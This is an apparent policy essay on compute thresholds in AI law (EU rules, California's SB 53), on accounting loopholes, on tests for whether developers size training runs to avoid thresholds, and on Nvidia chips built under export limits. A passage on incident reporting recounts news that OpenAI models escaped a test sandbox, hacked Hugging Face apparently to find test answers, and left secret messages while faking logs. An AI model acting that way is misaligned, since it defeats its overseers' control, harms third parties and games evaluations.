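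The rule can leave a model above 10^25 operations with no one responsible for notifying the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another independently adds 2.9 × 10^24, for a total of 1.19 × 10^25. The first company's model is under the threshold, and the second company's addition is just short of a third of the original. If the second company had added 3.1 × 10^24, it would have become the provider, and its total would apparently have been the full 1.21 × 10^25, because the Commission counts reused weights. The one-third figure is only an indication, though, and the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold.

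The room is larger in absolute terms for bigger models. A company could modify a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations using almost 2 × 10^25 more, nearly twice the European threshold, without becoming its provider.

SB 53 has no such fraction. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a company building on another's open model counts only its own additions. But the sentence on what to include could also mean that the original run counts, whoever carried it out. The vetoed SB 1047 was clearer, as it would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune an already covered model.

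### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known accounting dispute was over the cost of training DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data.

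Much of the coverage repeated DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure without explaining that it covers one training run at an assumed price. *LLMs4All* (2025), an academic review of language models, compares it with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and calls DeepSeek-V3 significantly more cost-efficient. That may well be true, but the GPT-4 estimates may cover more than DeepSeek's own figure does. *How DeepSeek Did It*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the cost as astonishing, then lists what sceptics thought it left out, including salaries, buying and labelling data, failed runs, and other research and development.

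The cost of the missing items is unknown. DeepSeek gave no figure for the research it excluded, and the newsletter doesn't estimate the cost of the items on the sceptics' list. The published price also depends on the assumed rate for computing. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* assumes a lower rate and gets $2.9 million for almost the same number of hours.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the training cost of the Chinese model MiniMax-M1 as $0.53 million, less than a tenth of DeepSeek-V3's figure. The number is easy to misread because it covers only the reinforcement learning stage, which took 512 chips three weeks. Before that stage, the developers had continued pretraining an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens.

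*Olmo 3* objects to single dollar figures of this kind and reports elapsed time instead. Its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The 56 days include delays that a formula based on the model's design would miss, such as a training stage that stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable. The paper also notes that this time mostly reflects applying an existing recipe and doesn't include substantial new research.

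The $5.6 million figure was far below what DeepSeek spent on developing the model, but it was a much closer guide to the legal total, because the Commission also leaves out exploratory research. European law does not count most of what the sceptics complained about.

### What an accurate count can miss

Of the substitutes for compute mentioned earlier, fine-tuning and model expansion affect the count most directly. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examined both while Executive Order 14110 was in force. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could have stopped pretraining below the threshold, then continued training on general data and called it fine-tuning. SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines close that gap by adding a developer's own fine-tuning to the total.

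Pistillo and Villalobos did not want regulators to count all fine-tuning. It is usually a tiny addition, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They looked instead for the smallest amount that reliably improves a model. Using data behind the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022, they took the random variation in loss to be about 1 percent and decided that a fall of 2 percent would be a real improvement. With the law's exponent of 0.15, the compute needed is

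0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 percent more than the original training. They rounded this to 15 percent and proposed that fine-tuning should count once it passes that level. On the same curve, the Commission's one-third limit corresponds to a fall in loss of about 4 percent.

The 14.4 percent figure is a rough estimate. With an exponent of 0.05, the round figure used earlier for language models, the same 2 percent fall would take 50 percent more compute. The calculation also treats fine-tuning as extra pretraining, whereas developers often use it to improve particular skills with carefully chosen data. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a technique that greatly improved a model on some tasks with between 0.1 and 1 percent of its original compute. A percentage limit would miss such a change at whatever level the regulator set it.

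Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that model expansion, which enlarges a trained model and continues its training, saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train from scratch. The Commission counts the training of the reused weights, so the total for an expanded model includes both stages and may be accurate. But at those rates, an expanded model with a total of 9 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained from scratch with between 1.1 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators adjust the total for the saving. The wide range makes that difficult, and they caution that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure savings.

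Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier have the opposite worry, that the count is too easy to shrink. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, they recommend counting all the cost and compute that go into producing the finished system, because a narrower rule invites arguments over which operations were necessary. For instance, chips perform many multiplications by zero, which in theory contribute nothing, though the methods that cause them often improve a model. A developer could also describe data preparation as separate from training.

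They would allow two main exemptions. One is for free, openly available resources that already existed, because their history is often impossible to trace and everyone has access to them. A developer could exploit this exemption by releasing a half-finished model and then building on it as a public resource. Regulators could prevent this by counting anything the developer itself had released in, say, the previous six months. The Commission already counts reused weights, but its exemption for public synthetic data has no such time limit.

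The other exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data. Without it, a safety measure could push a developer over the threshold. But a developer could label ordinary improvements as safety work, so Casper and colleagues want an auditable justification for each item. They recommend that developers report every activity, its purpose, how they calculated its compute and why they left anything out. The Commission asks only for a total and a description of the method.

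They acknowledge that their broad count would add to the burden on companies and expose sensitive information, and that a company's general research will never divide neatly among its models. If legislators set a threshold with ordinary training runs in mind, counting failed runs would also lower that threshold in practice, and by different amounts for different companies. A developer that experiments a lot before training would cross it sooner than one that copied a published recipe, even if the two models were equally capable.

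The Commission departed from their advice on one item. They had praised its draft guidelines for counting the compute used to train a teacher model, whose outputs another model learns from, but the final version leaves that compute out.

### Is there a documented case of misreporting?

Pistillo and Villalobos, like Casper and colleagues, describe what developers could do, but neither paper documents a developer giving a regulator a false compute total. The only product Casper and colleagues single out is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted cost excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, even though R1's outputs helped train V3. DeepSeek published that cost in a technical paper rather than a report to a regulator, about eight months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The company disclosed that the figure left out earlier research, but the case still shows how easily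 a narrow figure can mislead the public.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that reporting is honest. The Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines only since 2 August 2026, and it keeps what companies send it confidential. Outsiders can check even less in California. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model, but the report doesn't have to include a compute total. A company that decides its model falls below 10^26 operations doesn't have to publish the calculation.

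A false report near a threshold would also be hard to prove. If a provider used 1.2 × 10^25 operations and reported 9.5 × 10^24, its figure would still be within the Commission's 30 percent margin. To prove cheating, a regulator would need evidence that the provider believed the higher number.

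## Are training runs being sized to stay under legal thresholds?

A developer can avoid the duties above a compute threshold without misreporting anything, by planning a smaller training run or stopping a run early. Similarly, taxpayers can earn a little less to stay in a lower bracket. Economists can test for this without relying on anyone to admit it, by comparing the number of cases on each side of a line with the numbers they would expect if the line did not exist.

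### The bunching test

Emmanuel Saez popularized the method with *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010), a study of American tax returns. If people adjust their earnings to the tax system, unusually many should report incomes near the points where the reward for earning one more dollar suddenly falls. Saez found a clear cluster at the income where the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, stops growing. Almost all of it came from the self-employed. Wage earners, whose employers report their pay to the tax authority, barely bunched, so some of the self-employed had probably changed what they reported rather than what they earned. Counting the cases near a threshold can't distinguish a change in reporting from a change in behavior.

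In the cases Saez studied, crossing the line changes the tax rate only on income above it. Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem (2013) studied Pakistan's income tax, where crossing certain lines raised the rate on a person's whole income. Economists call this a notch. In an invented example, people who earn up to 100,000 pay 5 percent of their total income in tax, and people who earn more pay 7.5 percent of their total income. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000. Someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 93,425, and would have to earn about 102,700 to keep as much as the first person. A notch should leave few people just above the line and a cluster just below it. Compute thresholds are notches because crossing one triggers all the duties at once.

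To measure the response, an economist sorts the cases into narrow bins and counts them. She fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the line, and extends the curve across the space she left out. The curve gives the number of cases to expect in each bin without the rule. Then

excess below = sum of (observed − expected) over the bins just under the line

missing above = sum of (expected − observed) over the bins just over the line

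If people moved from just above the line to just below it, the number missing above should about equal the excess below. Kleven and Waseem used that condition to work out how far above the line the gap extends.

They also found that most wage earners just above a line stayed there, even though they would have kept more money by earning less. People may not know about the line, or may not be able to adjust their hours. Developers face fewer obstacles because they work out the size of a large training run before they start it. They could probably stay just under a compute threshold if they wanted to.

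### Heavier cars in Japan

Koichiro Ito and James Sallee applied the test to cars in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018). Japan required cars to meet fuel economy targets that became easier in steps as weight increased. Under one version of the rules, a car of 1,265 kilograms had to travel 16 kilometres on a litre of petrol, and a car of 1,266 kilograms only 13. A manufacturer whose car fell a little short of its target could improve the engine or add weight.

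Ito and Sallee found spikes in the number of cars just above the steps, which is the favourable side here. They estimated that the rule had made about one car in ten heavier, by an average of roughly 110 kilograms. The extra weight made the cars burn more fuel and made them more dangerous to people in other cars.

The most convincing evidence came when the government changed the rules. It introduced a schedule with steps at different car weights, and the spikes moved to the new steps. It's hard to think of another reason manufacturers would suddenly prefer those weights. If the spikes had an ordinary engineering cause, such as a popular chassis, they would have stayed where they were.

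The manufacturers changed the actual weight of their cars, so they didn't have to lie about it and the government's measurements stayed accurate. A developer who trains with 9.5 × 10^25 operations to stay under a threshold of 10^26 would be doing much the same.

But the car study had advantages that a study of AI models would lack. Manufacturers publish the weight of every car model to the kilogram, and the study had thousands of models and several steps to compare.

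### Models around the two lines

No one appears to have published a bunching test on training compute, which would check whether training runs cluster just below a legal threshold. The claim that developers aim to stay just under the thresholds is so far a prediction. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers worry companies will stay just below 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to stay under the $500 million revenue threshold, but it gives no example of either.

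Epoch AI's outside estimates are a natural source of evidence. A CSIS count from May 2026 gives a rough picture, with about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and three above 10^26. So many models have crossed the European threshold of 10^25 that the leading companies are plainly not avoiding it as a general rule. A smaller developer could still be keeping a model just below 10^25, but the count doesn't cover models under that threshold.

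The three models above 10^26 are more informative. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, weeks after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Runs of that size take months, so both companies must have done most of the training while the order still required anyone planning such a run to tell the government. The reporting requirement evidently didn't stop them, but it was light, and the laws that followed require more.

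Few models seem to have joined them since. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that outside analysts put only a few models above the Californian threshold, and the CSIS count was still three seven months later. California's governor had signed SB 53 in September 2025, so this pattern would be expected if companies were avoiding the threshold, but greater secrecy among companies would produce the same pattern in outside estimates. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer that uses Epoch AI's data, plots leading models from 2020 to 2025 against the legal threshold. The only Claude model it names is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, although Anthropic released several more powerful ones in 2025.

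### Why the estimates can't reveal a pile

Even if the outside estimates covered every model, they would be too rough for the test. Suppose that, without any law, developers would train 40 models in each tenfold range of compute, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Then 8 models would fall between the threshold and about 1.6 times the threshold, a bin 0.2 wide on that scale, and another 8 would fall in the equally wide bin just below.

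Suppose that a law takes effect and all 8 developers who would have landed just above the line move just below it. The upper bin falls to 0 and the lower bin rises to 16, a difference of 16 models. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 4, the square root of the 16 models in the two bins, so the bunching would be obvious to anyone who knew the true totals.

Outsiders don't know the true totals. If a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the error is 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, which is wider than the bins. A model that really sits just below the line is then almost as likely to appear in the bin above as in its own. Its chance of appearing in its own bin is about 26 percent, and its chance of appearing in the neighbouring one is about 21 percent. Each of the 8 moves adds to one bin and removes from the other, so the expected difference is

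16 × (0.257 − 0.209) ≈ 0.8

| Typical error in the compute estimates | Expected difference between the bins | Typical difference from chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 |
| About 25 percent | 6.7 | 4 |
| A factor of two | 0.8 | 4 |

If compute estimates are off by a factor of two, the data would look the same whether every developer near the threshold were avoiding it or none were. Wider bins help a little. With bins half an order of magnitude wide, the expected difference rises to about 3 models, but the typical difference from chance rises to about 6. For the expected difference in the narrow bins to be twice the typical difference from chance, there would have to be about 110 times as many models, or more than 4,000 per order of magnitude of compute.

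The real counts are smaller than the invented ones. With fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26, a bin of that width would hold about three. Above 10^26 there are too few models to fit a curve, so nobody can estimate how many there would be without a law.

Estimates of training compute can plausibly be off by a factor of two. DeepSeek published far more about the training of DeepSeek-V3 than most companies do about their models, yet reasonable assumptions still give totals from 2.9 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24 operations. For closed models, estimates depend on clues such as the size of a company's chip clusters.

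Epoch AI has inferred the training compute of some closed models from their benchmark scores, and these estimates could completely hide avoidance of a legal threshold. If a developer keeps a run below the threshold and makes up the difference with better algorithms, an analyst who works backwards from the model's scores will overestimate its compute and place it above the threshold. The more the algorithms raise the scores, the larger the overestimate will be.

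So the outside data offer very little evidence either way. Even if they show no cluster of training runs just below the thresholds, that is not a good reason to believe that companies ignore the thresholds.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, which he credited to better algorithms. McCandlish was one of the lead authors of the first well-known scaling laws for language models, in 2020, so he is unlikely to undervalue compute.

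McCandlish's claim is better evidence than any outside estimate because Anthropic has the records of its own training runs. If he is right, a leading AI company has trained most of its models with less compute than the threshold three American states use to define a frontier model. California's frontier-model duties wouldn't apply to those Claude models. The Carnegie Endowment notes that most requirements of SB 53, the California law, apply only when the developer exceeds the revenue threshold and the model exceeds the compute threshold.

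His statement doesn't establish why the models are below the threshold, and he gave no totals for individual models. A series of models at 9 × 10^25 would look suspicious, but models at 3 × 10^25 would suggest that the threshold played no part, since a developer who only wanted to escape the law would have no reason to stop so far below it.

He also didn't explain how Anthropic counts training compute. SB 53 counts more than pretraining, but many published figures cover only pretraining, so a model could be below 10^26 on one count and above it on the other. Nor did he say which models were the exceptions. "Most" allows for one or more models above the threshold, and those could have the most dangerous abilities.

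Better algorithms don't explain everything even if they are as good as he suggests. Suppose that capability depends on effective compute, which is the actual compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the recipe, E:

capability = a + b × log(E × C) = a + b × log E + b × log C

A better recipe raises E, and capability rises with it. But E does not appear in the last term, so ten times the compute still adds b points, as it did with the old recipe. A company that wants the best model it can afford therefore has the same reason to buy more compute as before, and compute for leading models did keep growing while recipes improved. Efficiency drift can explain how Anthropic makes very good models with less than 10^26 operations, but not why it doesn't use the same algorithms with more.

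### What a developer gains by staying below

The law is one possible reason, so it matters how much a developer would save by staying under the legal threshold. Events in the summer of 2026 tested SB 53's duty to report incidents, which turned out to be narrow.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment while the company was measuring their hacking ability with the usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that could fetch software from the outside, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model took part. Mission Local reports that around 700 of OpenAI's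 agents (copies of its models working without supervision) joined the attack.

At a State Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He meant a threshold of harm, and officials did not cite compute in their explanations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what counts as a critical safety incident. Stolen model weights (a model's trained parameters) and loss of control count if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for much larger disasters. There are no reports that the attack hurt anyone.

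The remaining kind of incident, which needs no victim, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. But the deception has to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to produce it. KQED concludes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not deception. Mission Local, citing the independent investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like an attempt to deceive OpenAI. A regulator could use this to argue that the incident was reportable. The state's emergency office took the narrower view, and its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended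 to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. He may be right about the kind of incident, since SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, including cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this clearly raised the risk of serious harm. But SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10^26 operations. Under either bill, a model trained with less would normally be exempt from the reporting duty, whatever it did.

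Two gaps can therefore keep an incident out of the state's files. Mission Local adds that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed incidents in which their models got into other organisations' systems, and that SB 53 didn't cover those either. The lack of injuries is enough to explain why. But if some of the models involved were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the law wouldn't have covered those incidents even if somebody had been hurt. Outsiders can't tell from McCandlish's statement which Claude models are below that threshold.

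For most of 2026, a large developer gained little in California by keeping a model under the threshold. It would avoid a transparency report on that model and a duty to report very serious incidents. If it had already trained another model above the threshold, it would still need a published safety framework for that one. A model between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would still fall under the heavier European duties if the company sold it in Europe. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, which also suggests that the law was not a heavy burden.

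The savings from staying under the threshold could soon grow. In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including wider incident reporting, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, and its recommendations need the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt someone, and the deadline for most reports would fall from fifteen days to two, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. These changes would close the gap that left the Hugging Face attack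 outside the reporting rules.

The long list of recommendations in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) includes licensed auditors, emergency shutdowns and limits on the use of AI to design AI, but no change to the threshold of 10^26 operations. The five proposals that Wiblin singles out and the three in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) don't change it either. The governor's announcement refers to standards for "all AI companies", while Wiblin describes them as applying to every large frontier company. If Wiblin's reading is right and the definition of a frontier developer stays as it is, the threshold would determine who faces mandatory audits and a possible shutdown order. Developers would then have a much stronger reason to stay under it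 than they have had so far.

According to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53's supporters responded to opposition by removing models below the compute threshold from the bill's scope and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The bill's text, as reproduced by AGORA, includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

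### Four reasons for a run below the line

Plenty of evidence shows that efficiency drift makes it possible to train a good model below a threshold. In spring 2024, a year after GPT-4 came out, Hyperdimensional pointed to an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters, based on an outside estimate of GPT-4's size. Models that small were far below any legal threshold, so the laws can't have been the reason for the size. But drift doesn't make companies stop at a particular size, as the equation above shows, and it gives them no reason to stop just below a power of ten.

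A shortage of chips limits the size of training runs, and probably explains the size of those by DeepSeek and some other Chinese developers, whose access to the best chips is restricted by American export controls. The EU's duties had not begun when DeepSeek-V3 came out. With the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported, a run of 10^25 operations would have taken nearly four months at the utilisation the Commission assumes, about twice as long as the real run, so a lack of chips alone could have kept the model below the threshold. Shortage could also limit American companies' runs, because chips used to serve customers aren't available for training.

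The commercial explanation is that a bigger run isn't always worth the money. Larger models cost more to run, so a developer with millions of users may prefer a smaller model that it can improve in other ways. Hyperdimensional compares compute thresholds with American banking law, which places heavier duties on larger banks. Banks generally want to grow, so the law works against something they want, whereas AI companies would like to reduce compute anyway because it costs money. The same article repeated a rumour that the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that OpenAI was then offering were 80 to 90 percent smaller than the originals.

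No American compute threshold was in force between the end of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 and the start of SB 53 in January 2026, which makes the period useful for looking at commercial choices on their own. In that period xAI released Grok 4, trained with more than 10^26 operations, while OpenAI released GPT-5, which by Epoch AI's estimate took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI may have been considering the bills then before the California and New York legislatures, but the simplest reading is that a company can decide to train a smaller model for business reasons.

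The last remaining explanation is avoidance, which is most plausible for a developer whose preferred run is only slightly above a threshold. In the invented example from earlier, only developers planning runs of up to 1.8 times the threshold had a reason to stay below it. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 had passed 10^26 operations by February 2025, and at fourfold growth a year the leading runs of February 2026 would have used at least 4 × 10^26. In the example, a developer that held such a run under 10^26 would give up six points of capability, worth $120 million, to save $50 million in duties. On those numbers, avoidance makes no sense for Anthropic if it would otherwise have kept up with the trend. It may never have planned runs that large, in which case the comparison does not apply.

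For the Claude models, better algorithms and commercial choice together seem a more likely explanation than avoidance of legal thresholds, mainly because SB 53 required so little in 2026 and the European duties applied regardless. I am less confident in this judgement for 2027, when New York's and Illinois's laws take effect and California may have adopted stricter rules.

### Evidence that could separate them

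The European Commission is best placed to run a proper bunching test, because developers notify it of their own compute totals and would face legal risk for deliberately misstating them. If these totals are accurate to within about 25 percent, the expected difference in the worked example rises from 0.8 models to 6.7, which would be noticeable but still weak evidence.

However, the notifications cover only models above the threshold, so they would miss any cluster below it. To see those models, the Commission would have to ask for the documentation that the AI Act requires from providers of smaller general-purpose models, which includes the compute they used. Providers of many open models don't have to keep that documentation, so part of the cluster could still be missing. The public will see less than the Commission. The Act requires a public list of models with systemic risk, but a list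 of names would at most show which models had crossed the threshold.

California has no equivalent source, though one recommendation in the November report might create one. Wiblin explains that companies would have to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. Those reports wouldn't give a total for each model, but they could show whether a company that kept its training runs small was short of chips or was using them for something else. Wiblin warns that the law would need a definition of AI research that companies can't get around by relabelling their work.

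Timing could also help, if researchers count from when developers began to expect a law. Efficiency improves gradually and chip supply depends on factory deliveries, so neither should cause a sudden change in run sizes at that point. For SB 53, researchers would compare runs that companies planned before the summer of 2025 with runs they planned afterwards. The planning date matters more than the release date, but companies rarely publish it.

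The Japanese study suggests a better test, which is to see what happens when a threshold changes. One proposal would lower the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. If legislators adopt it, any cluster of models that avoidance had created below 10^26 should disappear over the following year or two, and developers who had been training at 5 × 10^25 would have a new reason to shrink their runs. Models that were below 10^26 because of their algorithms or running costs would stay where they were.

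Internal documents would be the most direct evidence. A planning memo showing that a developer chose a run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations over one of 1.3 × 10^26 because of the reporting duties would settle the matter for that model without any statistics. Regulators could also look for runs that a developer stopped early while the loss was still falling as expected, or for a cluster that stood idle afterwards. Internal documents usually become public through lawsuits or whistleblowers. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the cyberattacks, but that case concerns what the agents did, so there is no particular reason to expect it to reveal how OpenAI sizes its training runs.

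## What happened when chip makers had to design to a limit?

Since 2022 Nvidia has designed a series of AI chips to fit under American limits on exports to China. Their specifications are public, and nobody disputes why the company made them, so they are much easier to study than training runs. Several times, the US government changed what it measured and Nvidia then changed its chips.

### Cutting the links between chips

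The first limits came in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports for the US Commerce Department. From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it reached a certain score for arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The chip's links to its own working memory did not count. The Bureau presumed that it would refuse most applications, so the licence requirement was close to a ban.

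The arithmetic score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Bureau later named this score total processing performance, or TPP. The limit was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit ones. Nvidia's A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its successor, the H100, scores 15,832.

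Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but that figure assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. The Bureau counts the speed without this shortcut, which is half as high, and uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Chip makers therefore have far less discretion over the reported figure than AI developers have when they estimate a training total.

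The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by staying outside one of them. Nvidia kept its chips' arithmetic speed and slowed the links between them. The A800 was an A100 with links of 400 GB/s instead of 600, and the H800 was an H100 with 400 instead of 900. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed, so a software limit that buyers could remove would not have exempted a chip.

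Slower links can delay training because a large model is spread over many chips that constantly exchange results. Sending 9 gigabytes takes at least 10 milliseconds at 900 GB/s and 22.5 milliseconds at 400 GB/s, and a chip may sit idle until the data arrives. Developers can reduce the delay by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links didn't stop a Chinese company from training a strong model. It's harder to say how much they slowed the training, because nobody has repeated the run on H100s.

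### Performance and density

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped link speed as a criterion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that parameter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) announced that it would restrict chips that exceeded either of two limits, whereas the earlier rule had restricted only chips that met both of its conditions. The two limits were the old one on arithmetic and a new one on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres.

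According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose an 800-square-millimetre chip has a TPP of 4,800, and so a density of 6 (TPP divided by area). If it were cut in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,400, below the old limit, but still a density of 6. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) lists all the limits for data-centre chips.

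| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies the Bureau, which has 25 days to review the sale |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies the Bureau, which has 25 days to review the sale |

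Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scored about 5,285. Chinese companies had been taking these cards apart and rebuilding them as AI accelerators, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. Nvidia then released the RTX 4090D for the Chinese market, with a TPP of about 4,700.

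The 4090D was only 2 percent under the limit, and it avoided the licence requirement partly because it was a gaming card. Its chip has an area of about 609 square millimetres, which gives a density of 7.7, high enough that the same chip would have needed a licence if sold for data centres.

Exporters could sell the original RTX 4090 in China if they notified the Bureau and it raised no objection, but Nvidia still released a card with 11 percent less computing power. This suggests that manufacturers may redesign a product to avoid a review, not only a ban, although Nvidia may have expected the Bureau to refuse.

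### The H20

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China was the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Either figure gives the same score:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent below 2,400. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 also needed a density under 3.2 to escape the rule. Wccftech reports that 78 of the H20's 144 blocks of processing cores are active, which suggests that it uses the same silicon as the H100 with much of it switched off. The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimetres, so the H20's density would be 2,368 / 814 = 2.9. Making a slower chip this way is expensive, but the unused area helps to keep the density down.

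Nvidia also gave the H20 900 GB/s links, the same speed as the H100's. Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* contrasts this with the A800's 400 GB/s. Ordinary progress in chip design can't explain the change, because Nvidia cut the link speed when the rule limited it and restored it once the rule no longer did. Japanese car makers' favoured weights likewise moved when the fuel economy steps moved.

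| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15 percent |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 119 percent |
| Memory size | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120 percent |
| Links to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100 percent |

None of the 2023 limits covered memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory. The H20 has eight times as much memory bandwidth per unit of TPP as the H100.

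This helps when a finished model writes text, because the chip has to read all the parameters in use from memory for each token. Suppose a dense model has 50 billion parameters of one byte each. The H20 can read them at most 80 times a second and the H100 only 67 times, so for a single user the H20 could write about a fifth faster. At two operations per parameter, 80 tokens a second take 8 trillion operations per second, less than 3 percent of what the H20 can do.

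Companies usually answer many users at once, which changes the comparison. The chip can read the parameters once for the whole group, but each extra user adds arithmetic. On these figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. With 295 users, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast. Real chips don't reach their maximum arithmetic or memory speeds. They also have to read data about each user's conversation from memory, which shifts the balance somewhat towards the H20.

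The H20 is much worse than the H100 at tasks limited by arithmetic. Reading a prompt is one such task, because a chip can process the prompt's tokens together. A 10,000-token prompt would take the H20 at least 3.4 seconds, compared with half a second for the H100. Pretraining is also limited by arithmetic. At 50 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^25 operations in about 23 days, while 10,000 H20s would need 156. The limit therefore did much of what the Bureau wanted for large training runs, but it left Chinese companies with a good chip for running models. Such a chip also helps with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model writes huge numbers of attempts.

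These comparisons come from specifications, and published side-by-side measurements of the two chips writing text are scarce. Wccftech puts the H20 28 percent behind the fastest H100, apparently based on a result from Geekbench 6, a general benchmark. Geekbench doesn't measure how fast a language model writes, so the figure can't confirm the H20's advantage there. But the 28 percent gap is far smaller than the 85 percent gap in TPP, so Nvidia seems to have cut the chip's other abilities much less than the kind of arithmetic the rule scored. For instance, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic fell by only about a third, from 67 to 44 trillion operations per second.

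### How Washington responded

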